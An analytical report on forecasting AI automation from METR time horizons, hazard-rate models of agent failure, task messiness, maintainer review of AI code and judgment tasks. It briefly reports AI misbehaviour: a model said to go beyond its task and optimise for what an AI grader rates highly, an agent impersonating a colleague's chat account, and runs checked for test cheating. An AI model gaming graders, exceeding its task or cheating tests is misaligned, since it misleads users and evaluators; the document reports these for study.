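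Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, notes that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. When he treats the jump separately, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. A forum user reached a similar but weaker conclusion in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), finding that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the chart well. Both readings leave some acceleration after the jump. Over a year, the difference between 1.4 and 1.9 times the old pace is six months of progress at the old pace.

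The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were the main evidence Anthropic let METR publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That is a fair defence of METR, but it requires readers to trust evidence they haven't seen. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did a more independent check using public data. He expected to cast doubt on the result but, according to 80,000 Hours, came away convinced.

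The most important limitation for the order of automation is the kind of task METR measured. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. If the pace of progress doubled on those tasks and stayed the same on messy ones, messy work would fall behind by another year of old-pace progress each calendar year, and the feedback that was supposed to shorten the lag would lengthen it. But benchmarks can also miss progress on hard work. METR observes that improvement in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even while AI has been helping to solve famous open problems.

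The time-horizon series does not yet show a doubled pace either. Dividing January's doubling time of 89 days by 1.9 would give about 47 days, far below the 3.6 months reported in the press. The comparison is rough, partly because the horizon series covers public models from several companies. A trend fitted over several years would also hide a recent acceleration. Still, applying Anthropic's speed-up directly to the horizons goes beyond what METR has measured.

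### Forecasts after the study

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. This is close to the factor of 1.74 (2^0.8) that results from attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale. Three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive settings of their model.

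They now forecast mainly a "superhuman AI researcher," roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. For the earlier milestone of an automated coder, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's study, all the forecasters expected the superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their methods gave these dates:

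| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress, measured as research judgment, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
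| Keep only the AI Futures simulations that match METR's estimated speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In that case, people would still notice an order in which tasks were automated, but AI would automate the last kinds of office work within months of automating AI research.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on the same recent data from one company. The February date comes from a part of the model's range that its makers had considered very unlikely, and they could not yet explain why the model had been wrong. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

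Their view had also changed greatly within the year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November they put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of that scenario. The two comparisons use different measures, so they don't contradict each other. But a forecast about all office work should probably not depend so heavily on a single report on one company.

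### Why growth could slow

Horizons may have grown rapidly since 2024 because developers began to use much more computation for reinforcement learning at about that time, and they can't keep increasing it at that rate. Reinforcement learning started as a small share of training computation. If that share was 1%, a tenfold increase would raise the total by only 9%, and a second would bring it to about twice the original. A third would bring it to about 11 times the original. From then on, reinforcement learning could grow only about as fast as total training computation, and horizons might return to doubling every seven months or so.

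Kwa and colleagues warned in their original paper that training models to act as agents could be a one-time boost from easy gains, though they thought it would more likely than not speed up growth. Ord has suggested that letting models use more computation on each task drove much of the recent progress, and the cost of doing so limits how long this can continue. Leaving aside any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly.

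No clear slowdown had appeared by November 2026. The reported doubling time was still about half the long-run figure, and METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck at Anthropic in the next 12 months. METR was not confident about this, having changed its mind several times during the study. AI's help with research could also hide a slowdown for a while, if that help grew as the gains from extra reinforcement learning shrank.

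If reinforcement learning stopped delivering such large gains, checkable work would probably slow first, because developers have used the method most heavily there. The gap in horizons might narrow without vague work becoming automatable any earlier. If both kinds of work slowed together, the wait for vague work would lengthen. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months for one more year and every 7 months after that, a 100-fold gap would take about 35 months to cross, compared with 24 if the faster pace continued.

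## Whether length itself makes a task hard

Forecasts based on time horizons assume that longer tasks are harder, but the reason isn't obvious. A two-day job may consist of one day's work followed by another, and an AI that can do the first day's work should also be able to do the second's. Length may matter only because each extra step adds another chance of a mistake, in which case greater reliability would let AI do long tasks of every kind. But long tasks also tend to involve more constraints to remember, more hidden information and more early choices that affect later work. If these account for most of the difficulty, AI could manage a long series of routine steps well before it can manage some shorter jobs that have these features.

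### A constant chance of failure

The simplest model of the effect of length comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose an agent has the same small chance *q* of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of human working time. It gets through one minute with probability 1 − *q*, and through *t* minutes with probability (1 − *q*)^*t*. If *T*₅₀ is the length at which success falls to one half, then

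$$S(t) = (1-q)^t = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

The agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts how far the 80% horizon lies below the 50% horizon:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322$$

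By the same rule, the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought the shortfall from 0.322 was within the margin of error, but other models also fall short. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which gives ratios between 0.17 and 0.25. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fits curves to METR's published results for more recent models. The slopes imply ratios of 0.27 for o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5 on METR's older tasks. On the newer tasks, only one of the ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes had a ratio above 0.25.

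A low ratio means that success falls more slowly with length than a constant failure rate predicts. The next table shows this for the invented model used earlier, with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6, which gives a ratio of one fifth:

| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
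| 4 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 14% |

The agent does worse on short tasks than the constant-rate model predicts, and much better on long ones.

### Falling failure rates or mixed tasks

One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this and gave up the constant rate. He had been persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

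$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here *λ* sets the overall length scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. They changed little as models improved, so nearly all the progress came from changes in *λ*.

For people, *k* was about 0.37, which means that their success falls off even more slowly on long tasks. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant failure rate would have left 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's 2025 paper gives about 6%, because it halves the success rate at each doubling of length where the model squares it.)

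But curves like these also appear when some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, with a half-life of eight hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. Its average success rate is 80% on tasks of about 20 minutes and 50% on tasks of about 91 minutes. The ratio of these lengths is 0.22, close to what METR found, even though the agent's failure rate never falls during a task. The longer tasks it completes are mostly from the easy half.

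Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao shows that a time-horizon curve alone can't rule it out. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, falling, constant and rising failure rates can all produce exactly the same curve.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind, so the horizon for two successes in a row should be half the ordinary horizon. It should be less than half if failure becomes less likely during a task, and more than half if failure becomes more likely.

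In METR's newer data, Zhao's median estimate across 20 models is about 63%. No model in the main analyses showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate, and several leading models showed evidence of a rising one. When Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, the evidence of a rising rate disappeared for all ten leading models in the newer data. The method also assumes that short and long tasks contain the same mix of difficulty per minute, which the data can't confirm. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, so it gives better reason to doubt Ord's second view than to conclude that the failure rate rises.

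Zhao also cites a simpler finding, by Nguyen and Fithian, that may matter more. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a METR task had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. If random slips caused most failures on long tasks, an agent would often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, but usually it can either do a particular task consistently or not at all.

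### Catching and repairing errors

The constant-rate model assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, although real agents can sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. Ord initially took the model's good fit as a sign that agents recover poorly from their mistakes.

Suppose an agent gets each of 100 steps wrong 2% of the time, and one unrepaired mistake ruins the task:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed at 50% success |
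|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 34 |
| 50% | 37% | 69 |
| 90% | 82% | 346 |
| 99% | 98% | 3,465 |

Repairing half of its mistakes helps an agent as much as making half as many. To repair 90%, it might notice 95% and fix 95% of those. Noticing mistakes is much easier when the agent can run tests, which is one reason long but checkable software jobs go comparatively well.

Kwa and colleagues found some evidence that models have become better at recovering from mistakes. They read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only 2. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, twice as many as GPT-4. The two sets of failures aren't directly comparable, because o1 succeeded at more tasks and the ones it failed were harder.

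### Length with everything else removed

To isolate the effect of length, researchers need a task they can extend without making any step harder. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built one in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had nothing to plan and needed no outside knowledge, so if it failed after many turns, it had failed to carry out simple instructions.

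They first worked out how accuracy on one step affects the length of task a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with success rate *s* is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes a 69-step task half the time. At 99.9%, it completes a 693-step task half the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the model could complete tasks ten times as long. Time horizons can therefore keep growing exponentially even when scores on short tasks have almost stopped rising.

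Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but none completed many turns when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than 15 turns at 50% success. Larger models completed more turns, although the smaller ones already had all the knowledge they needed.

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, whereas the constant-rate model assumes it stays the same. Sinha and colleagues considered two causes. The context (the text a model has in view, including its own earlier answers) might become harder to handle as it gets longer, or the mistakes in it might lead to more mistakes. To separate these causes, they replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

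Both causes mattered. Accuracy on turn 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Very large models showed almost no drop from length alone, but they still made more mistakes when the history contained earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because a language model learns to continue text in the way it began, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum likely.

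Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each answer without referring back to the earlier ones. For models that don't reason first, removing old turns from the context helped more than asking them to check their own answers.

In a final experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave leading models all the words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

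| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |

The last column assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. All four models would look nearly perfect on a test of single steps, but GPT-5 could do a task 18 times as long as the longest Gemini could do.

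The experiment is a fair test of carrying out routine steps, but it gives little evidence about other parts of long work. Numbers can be added in any order, so the steps in the final test don't strictly depend on the ones before them. An agent that could write code would also do the sum with a short program. Sinha and colleagues report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests too, though they warn that success on their own task is necessary for long work but not sufficient.

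### Lengthening realistic tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tries to vary task length in more realistic work. Its benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A task's length is the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't make the task longer. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes at least eight actions.

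Depth extension lengthens a task by inserting steps that the agent can't skip, such as extra permission checks before it changes a file. Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one, so the agent also has to keep track of them all. For example, a robot might have to stack some cubes and then line up spheres without knocking the cubes over.

GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet held steady or declined gradually over the first few extensions of a task, then failed at almost everything after a few more. This sharp drop came very early on website tasks and later on operating system and database tasks. Robots did steadily worse with even small extensions.

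If the failure rate were constant, each added subtask would lower the overall success rate by less than the one before. With a 90% chance of success on each subtask, for example, the overall rate goes from 90% to 81% to 73%. A plateau followed by a collapse instead suggests that failure becomes more likely as a task continues, and Zhao's estimates give some support to this. But HORIZON's longer tasks are also more complex, because extra permission checks add conditions to satisfy and joined tasks add things to remember. In addition, both models were well behind the best available by the time the study appeared.

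Wang and colleagues then had a language model sort the failures into seven categories. On 40 runs, its labels agreed well with those of a human expert. They report that planning errors and forgetting come to dominate as tasks get longer. Three of the categories were rare in short tasks:

- **Memory limitation:** the information is no longer available to the agent. For instance, it scrolls down a list of contributors until the earlier numbers drop out of its context.
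- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the information is still in the context, but the agent doesn't use it. One example is an agent told never to touch the payments tables in a database, which later proposes deleting an index on them.
- **Accumulated errors:** the agent builds on an earlier mistake. An early table might wrongly include deleted records, for example, and every later calculation then uses that table.

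A longer context could fix the memory limitation, but it wouldn't make the agent attend to an instruction it already has. This kind of forgetting can also make two halves of a project harder to do together than separately, because an agent given only the second half would receive the instruction about the payments tables at the start.

### Partial credit on long office tasks

On *OSWorld 2.0*, the benchmark of long computer-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks at launch but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, which suggests that it often did part of the work on tasks it failed.

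Tasks have an average of about 27 scored checkpoints. If Opus 4.8 had failed independently at each one, completing a fifth of the tasks would have required passing about 94% of the checkpoints, far more than it did. If instead a single fatal mistake came at a random point and lost all the credit after it, an agent that completed 20.6% of tasks would earn about 50% of the credit, much closer to the actual figure. This check is rough, because the checkpoints have no fixed order and some tasks may have been almost wholly beyond the agent, but the failures evidently came in clusters.

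The benchmark's makers found that agents handled individual actions well but lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They did worst on tasks that depended on information they had to find for themselves, such as an employee's details in an old report. They spent less than 7% of their effort detecting and repairing mistakes. Allowing more steps didn't help GPT-5.5, which completed about 14% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500.

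Success rates were lower on longer tasks, but length can't explain why they were also low on short ones. Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of all tasks, which take a median of 1.6 hours. Under the constant-rate model, an agent with that success rate at 1.6 hours should complete about half of 40-minute tasks, but Opus 4.7 completed no more than 24% of tasks under 45 minutes. Most of the difficulty must come from something that short tasks have as well.

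### Where errors enter

An early mistake can go unnoticed for most of a long run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

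The researchers had Claude read 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents and trace each failure to its source. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the agents came across evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Some part of the system flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

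Some of this follows from how the study was done. It looked only at failed runs and recorded the earliest mistake that led to each failure. It left out mistakes that agents fully repaired, so it can't show how often agents recover. An early median also doesn't prove that the first steps are especially dangerous, because an agent that makes several serious mistakes per run will usually make the first of them early.

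In most of these runs, the agents had the information they needed to find their mistake but ignored it. In 56 of the 95, the fault was in a plan or policy, and the agents would have repeated it if they had been returned to an earlier state. Doing so would have been enough in 35 runs.

### What the scaffold contributes

Some failures on long tasks come from the scaffold around the model. In a larger set of logs, the same researchers found that in 26 of 58 failed runs by one system, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge. The scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Such failures have more time to occur in longer runs, but these failures have little to do with how well a model can do long work.

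*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, and concludes that the scaffold, more than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. It also distinguishes the length of a task from the size of a model's context. A scaffold can fit a long task into a short context by summarizing earlier work, but the summary may leave out something the agent needs later. A model with a very large context may still start every session without any information from the last one.

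The survey lists how much scaffolds contribute overall as one of the main open questions. *OSWorld 2.0* provides one small measurement. When the scaffold let Opus 4.7 take several actions at each step, the share of tasks it completed rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, about five more tasks out of 108. With METR's curve and a *β* of 0.6, this is equivalent to completing tasks about 1.4 times as long. Opus 4.8 gained only about half as many percentage points. Such gains are useful but smaller than one doubling of the time horizon.

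### How much of the difficulty is length

GPT-5 could look up a word and add its number for 2,176 steps at 80% success, which is about six hours of human work if a person needs ten seconds per step. On METR's software tasks, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon was probably between 20 and 40 minutes. It could therefore keep doing simple steps for roughly ten times as long as it could do software work at the same reliability. The exact ratio means little, because arithmetic is unusually easy for a computer. Still, the number of steps seems to explain only a small part of why the best models of 2025 failed at long software tasks.

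Long tasks are probably hard mostly because they tend to have more constraints that stay in force, more hidden information, and more early choices that are hard to reverse. They are therefore likely to remain harder on average even if AI almost stops making careless mistakes. To measure properly how much of the difficulty comes from these features and how much from length itself, researchers would need to divide one real project into pieces of increasing length, each containing the one before, and have AI attempt each piece many times. Zhao proposes such an experiment.

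The number of hours a job takes is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI unless one also knows how much its parts depend on each other. Checking 5,000 expense claims against fixed rules might take a person months, but METR wouldn't count it as a long task, because it splits easily. Moving a company's payroll to a new system might take only three weeks, but an exception discovered on the second day could change what the agent should do on the fourteenth.

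## Whether vague instructions and the need for judgment add difficulty beyond length

Two tasks can take a person equally long but require different amounts of judgment. Suppose a programmer spends one afternoon fixing a bug that a failing test describes exactly, and another rewriting a program's error messages so that fewer customers call the help desk. For the second task, she has to decide what makes a good message. If AI fails at that task more often, something other than length must explain the extra failures. The instructions might leave out a fact, such as which customers call most often. The work might also have to meet an unwritten standard, or depend on a choice that her managers haven't made.

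### How messy METR's tasks are

Kwa and colleagues looked for such an effect with their messiness score, which counts how many of 16 common complications a task has. For example, a task earns one point if it limits a resource such as computing time, another if the situation is novel, and another if the surroundings change during the work. They scored a little over 100 tasks, leaving out those that take a person only a few seconds.

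The tasks were fairly clean, with an average messiness score of 3.2 and none above 8. Even so, among tasks of equal length, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional point of messiness.

The 8-point effect is what remains after accounting for length, so it should reflect complications that trouble AI more than they slow people. Complications that slow people down already make a task count as longer, so if a changing environment hurt people and AI equally, the whole effect would show up as extra length. Some of the 8 points may be an artefact, though. METR's average leaves out people who give up, so if a complication makes people quit instead of slowing them down, the recorded time stays short and the task looks unusually hard for AI, even though people struggled with it too.

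Length still mattered more within this set of tasks. On the success curve of the invented model from earlier (a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6), one point of messiness near the middle of the curve lowers success about as much as making the task 1.45 times as long. At that rate, going from a messiness score of 0 to 8 is like making a task 20 times as long, while the tasks' actual lengths varied by a factor of 1,800, from one minute to 30 hours.

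The messiness score also doesn't measure vagueness. A scarce resource can complicate a task with an exact goal, and a program graded all of these tasks, so each had a fixed definition of success. Kwa and colleagues came closest to isolating vagueness when they read 63 failed runs. They noticed that agents struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback, or when they had to look for information missing from the instructions, but this was an impression that the study didn't quantify. The later study that found almost no link between 25 graded properties of METR's tasks and their difficulty is another reason not to rely too much on the 8 points.

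### Extending the line beyond a score of 8

Choosing a research programme would probably score well above 8 for messiness, so forecasters might want to extend METR's line to such work. Suppose the invented model completes half of two-hour tasks with the average messiness of 3.2. If each further point lowers its success rate by 8 percentage points, the rate reaches zero at a score of about 9.5, and the line predicts a negative rate for anything messier.

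METR's S-shaped curve avoids that nonsense because it works with log-odds. Going from 50% to 42% lowers the log-odds by 0.32. If every further point does the same, success approaches zero without reaching it:

| Messiness score | Success on a two-hour task, straight line | Success, S-shaped curve | Cut in time horizon, S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 50% | 50% | None |
| 8 | 12% | 18% | 6-fold |
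| 12 | Below zero | 6% | 27-fold |
| 16 | Below zero | 2% | 120-fold |

The two methods give similar estimates up to a messiness score of 8 and diverge above it, where METR had no tasks to show which is more accurate. Even the estimate at 8 must be based on a minority of the tasks, since the average score was 3.2.

Both methods also assume that complications add up, but some probably make each other worse. An agent can cope with changing surroundings if it can undo its mistakes, and with irreversible mistakes if nothing changes while it thinks, but when it faces both, it has to act quickly and get everything right the first time. Other complications may overlap, so that the second adds less difficulty than it would alone. For example, if an agent has to search for information mainly because the situation is novel, counting the search and the novelty separately exaggerates the difficulty.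 The true figure for very messy work could therefore be well above or well below the table's.

### Similar improvement on messy and clean tasks

For forecasting, how quickly these lower success rates rise matters more than how low they are now. Kwa and colleagues found similar improvement on messier and cleaner tasks, and no sign of a plateau on the messier half, so even a large cut in the horizon may mean only a limited delay. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the six-fold cut at a score of 8 is 2.6 doublings, or a delay of nine months, and the speculative 120-fold cut at a score of 16 is a delay of about two years. At the long-run pace of seven months per doubling, the delays are 18 months and four years.

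For comparison, the AI 2027 forecasters allowed between 3 and 18 months for AI to learn to work without tests or a clear description of the goal. The calculation can't show whose estimate was right, but it suggests that their disagreement was reasonable.

If horizons grew more slowly on messy work than on clean work, the delay would keep growing, but the difference in growth rates could be hard to detect. For example, if they doubled every 7 months on clean work and every 10 months on messy work, the ratio between the two horizons would only double in two years, and a study with about 100 tasks and a dozen leading models might miss that. Kwa and colleagues found little evidence of slower progress on their more realistic tasks, but they don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work that would have to be automated to replace a software engineer. They suggest that accurate forecasts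 may require new, realistic benchmarks.

METR also measured time horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and requests from open-source programs. Its makers kept only tasks that were well specified and that a program could grade. Time horizons on it doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. One possible explanation is that AI improves faster on tasks with clearer instructions.

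Kwa and colleagues give a more mundane explanation, which is probably right. The human times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates of how long a task would take an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. These estimates fall furthest below the times METR's contractors needed on the easiest tasks. This makes weaker models' horizons look too short, so growth looks too fast. METR's own tasks are also well specified, so the comparison would be a poor test of vagueness anyway.

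### Code that passes its tests and fails review

Tests can show that code works, but the people who maintain a program usually want more than that. They read each pull request, a proposed change to the shared code, before they add it, and they may reject working code because the next person won't be able to understand it. Much of what they look for isn't stated in the task instructions, so a benchmark that only runs tests doesn't measure it.

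METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with a holistic assessment of the work's quality. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted changes that human developers had already made to open-source programs. METR checked whether the agent's version passed all the tests those developers had written.

METR considered whether missing instructions could explain the agent's poor work. Its staff read all the descriptions of the changes and concluded that none of the tasks required private knowledge. Some descriptions were short, and developers might have settled the details in private e-mails, but developers on these projects communicate in public, and their code is well organized and documented.

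Success fell substantially when METR judged the work holistically. METR now cites this as one reason an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs.

*AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a second-hand summary, gives a rough measure of the difference. It reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written pull requests that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing code quality and violations of their projects' conventions.

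Suppose the invented model's code passes the tests on half of its two-hour tasks, and maintainers reject half of what passes. A quarter of its attempts are usable. On METR's curve, a 25% success rate corresponds to tasks 3.6 times as long. That is a difference of 1.8 doublings in task length, or seven months of progress at the recent pace and 13 at the long-run pace.

The rejection rate can't be one half at every length. If maintainers rejected half of even the smallest fixes, AI would never succeed more than half the time, however short the task. They presumably accept most one-line repairs and reject well over half of the large changes, which give an agent more chances to write bad code. Tests would then overstate AI's abilities most on long tasks, and the gap between code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept would widen as models took on longer work, unless the models also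 got better at what maintainers care about.

The rejection of half the AI changes that passed the tests is also weaker evidence against AI than it seems, because maintainers reject plenty of code that people write. That rate should be compared with the rejection rate for human changes that pass the same tests. A rejected change may also need only a few minutes' tidying, in which case AI has still done most of the job.

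Not all the objections involve judgment, either. An agent can often learn a project's conventions from the surrounding code, and a developer can add them to the agent's instructions. Standards for code quality are harder to write down, and two experienced maintainers may disagree about them. The gap is therefore better evidence that judgment is difficult for AI if most rejections are about quality than if most are about conventions, in which case better instructions might remove much of the gap.

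METR's usual checks on its time horizons don't remove this gap. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and people then review those runs. This can catch a program that exploits a flaw in the test, but clumsy code that passes without cheating still counts as a success.

### METR's judgment tasks of November 2026

In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues included work that no program can grade. They also lengthened the part of the suite that programs can grade, and the reported one-week horizon and 3.6-month doubling time come from that part. Faisal says that GPT-6 Astra is one of the models that can complete week-long tasks, but that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

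One of the judgment tasks was to design a test of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models' failure at designing evaluations has several possible causes. Designing a good evaluation can take a long time, and it helps to know which evaluations METR already has and what its researchers argue about, which a capable outsider wouldn't know either. Neither press account gives the share of human designs that METR would have used, so it is hard to tell how far below people the models were. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many designs the staff read. Finding none useful among 10 would be compatible with a true success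 rate as high as 26%, while with 50 designs the limit would be about 6%.

The philosophy task is better evidence that judgment itself adds difficulty. The argument is on the page, so a model needs little background about METR. Reading an argument also usually takes far less than a week, so length can hardly explain why models that complete week-long software tasks do worse than people on this one. But the result depends on how METR decided which scores were right. If those scores came from other philosophers, people may have done well partly because they share those philosophers' training and tastes.

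Models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rated models' designs from a year ago "clearly below the bar" and rates those of newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so a design can evidently clear the bar without being useful to them. The summary of Faisal's article states that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, which seems to conflict with the newer models' rating.

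A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. We have no good way to compare that growth with a move from one verbal grade to another, so the improvement shows that progress on this kind of judgment hasn't stopped, but not how fast it is. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. He told MIT Technology Review that these tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify." METR has only a few of them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. He thinks researchers need to do much more to understand why.

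### Information that a question could supply

Some vague instructions can be cleared up with a question. An assistant told to "bring up the numbers for Thursday" can ask the manager which numbers they mean and find out in seconds. METR's older tasks can't show whether an AI would ask, because none of them involves another person. Agents on *OSWorld 2.0* sometimes guessed when they should have asked the user.

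Guessing at unstated details can ruin a long job, though it does little harm on a short one. Suppose the instructions leave one detail open for every hour of work, and an otherwise perfect AI guesses each detail correctly 95% of the time. It completes an eight-hour job without a wrong guess 66% of the time, but a 40-hour job only 13% of the time. Its 50% horizon is 13.5 hours. If it asked about half of the open details instead of guessing, its horizon would double to 27 hours. On a chart of time horizons, this AI would seem to have trouble with long tasks, but it fails them only because it doesn't ask enough questions.

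Answering a question usually takes much less time than a wrong guess wastes. If an answer takes a manager a minute and a wrong guess wastes two hours, the AI should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. Even 40 questions would take only 40 minutes of the manager's time over a week-long job. It is harder for an AI to notice that an instruction leaves a detail open, because an AI that sees only one reading has no reason to ask.

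People who are new to a workplace have the same difficulty. On repairs to METR's own code, a lack of background seems to have hindered AI and newcomers about equally. Newcomers learn the background as they continue to work there. Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as a milestone for their forecasts partly because new employees finish their induction and begin to produce value at around that point, although induction can take from a few weeks to more than a year. They suggest that an AI with a one-month horizon could pick up background as an employee does. If so, much of the difficulty with missing information should fade as horizons lengthen, without a separate breakthrough in handling vague instructions.

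But a model that can solve hard problems may still misunderstand a request. In November 2026, thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but was very bad at working out what the user wanted. He complained that it often went beyond its task and seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user intended. Most of the feedback he saw was negative, though some users liked the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had more work to do on making the new models pleasant to work with.

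These impressions don't come from an experiment, but if they are accurate, they are evidence against the idea that AI automatically gets better at vague requests as it gets better at everything else. They also suggest that models can overcome the problem, since thezvi thought earlier ones already had. An AI's grasp of what people want may depend heavily on what its developers choose to reward.

### Goals that nobody has settled

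Asking clarifying questions doesn't help when the person asked doesn't know the answer. Suppose a museum's trustees want a plan to "make the museum matter more to the city". One wants more school visits, another wants a famous exhibition, and the rest haven't given it much thought. An AI can interview all of them and still have no agreed goal. Lee points out that in ordinary workplaces it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing.

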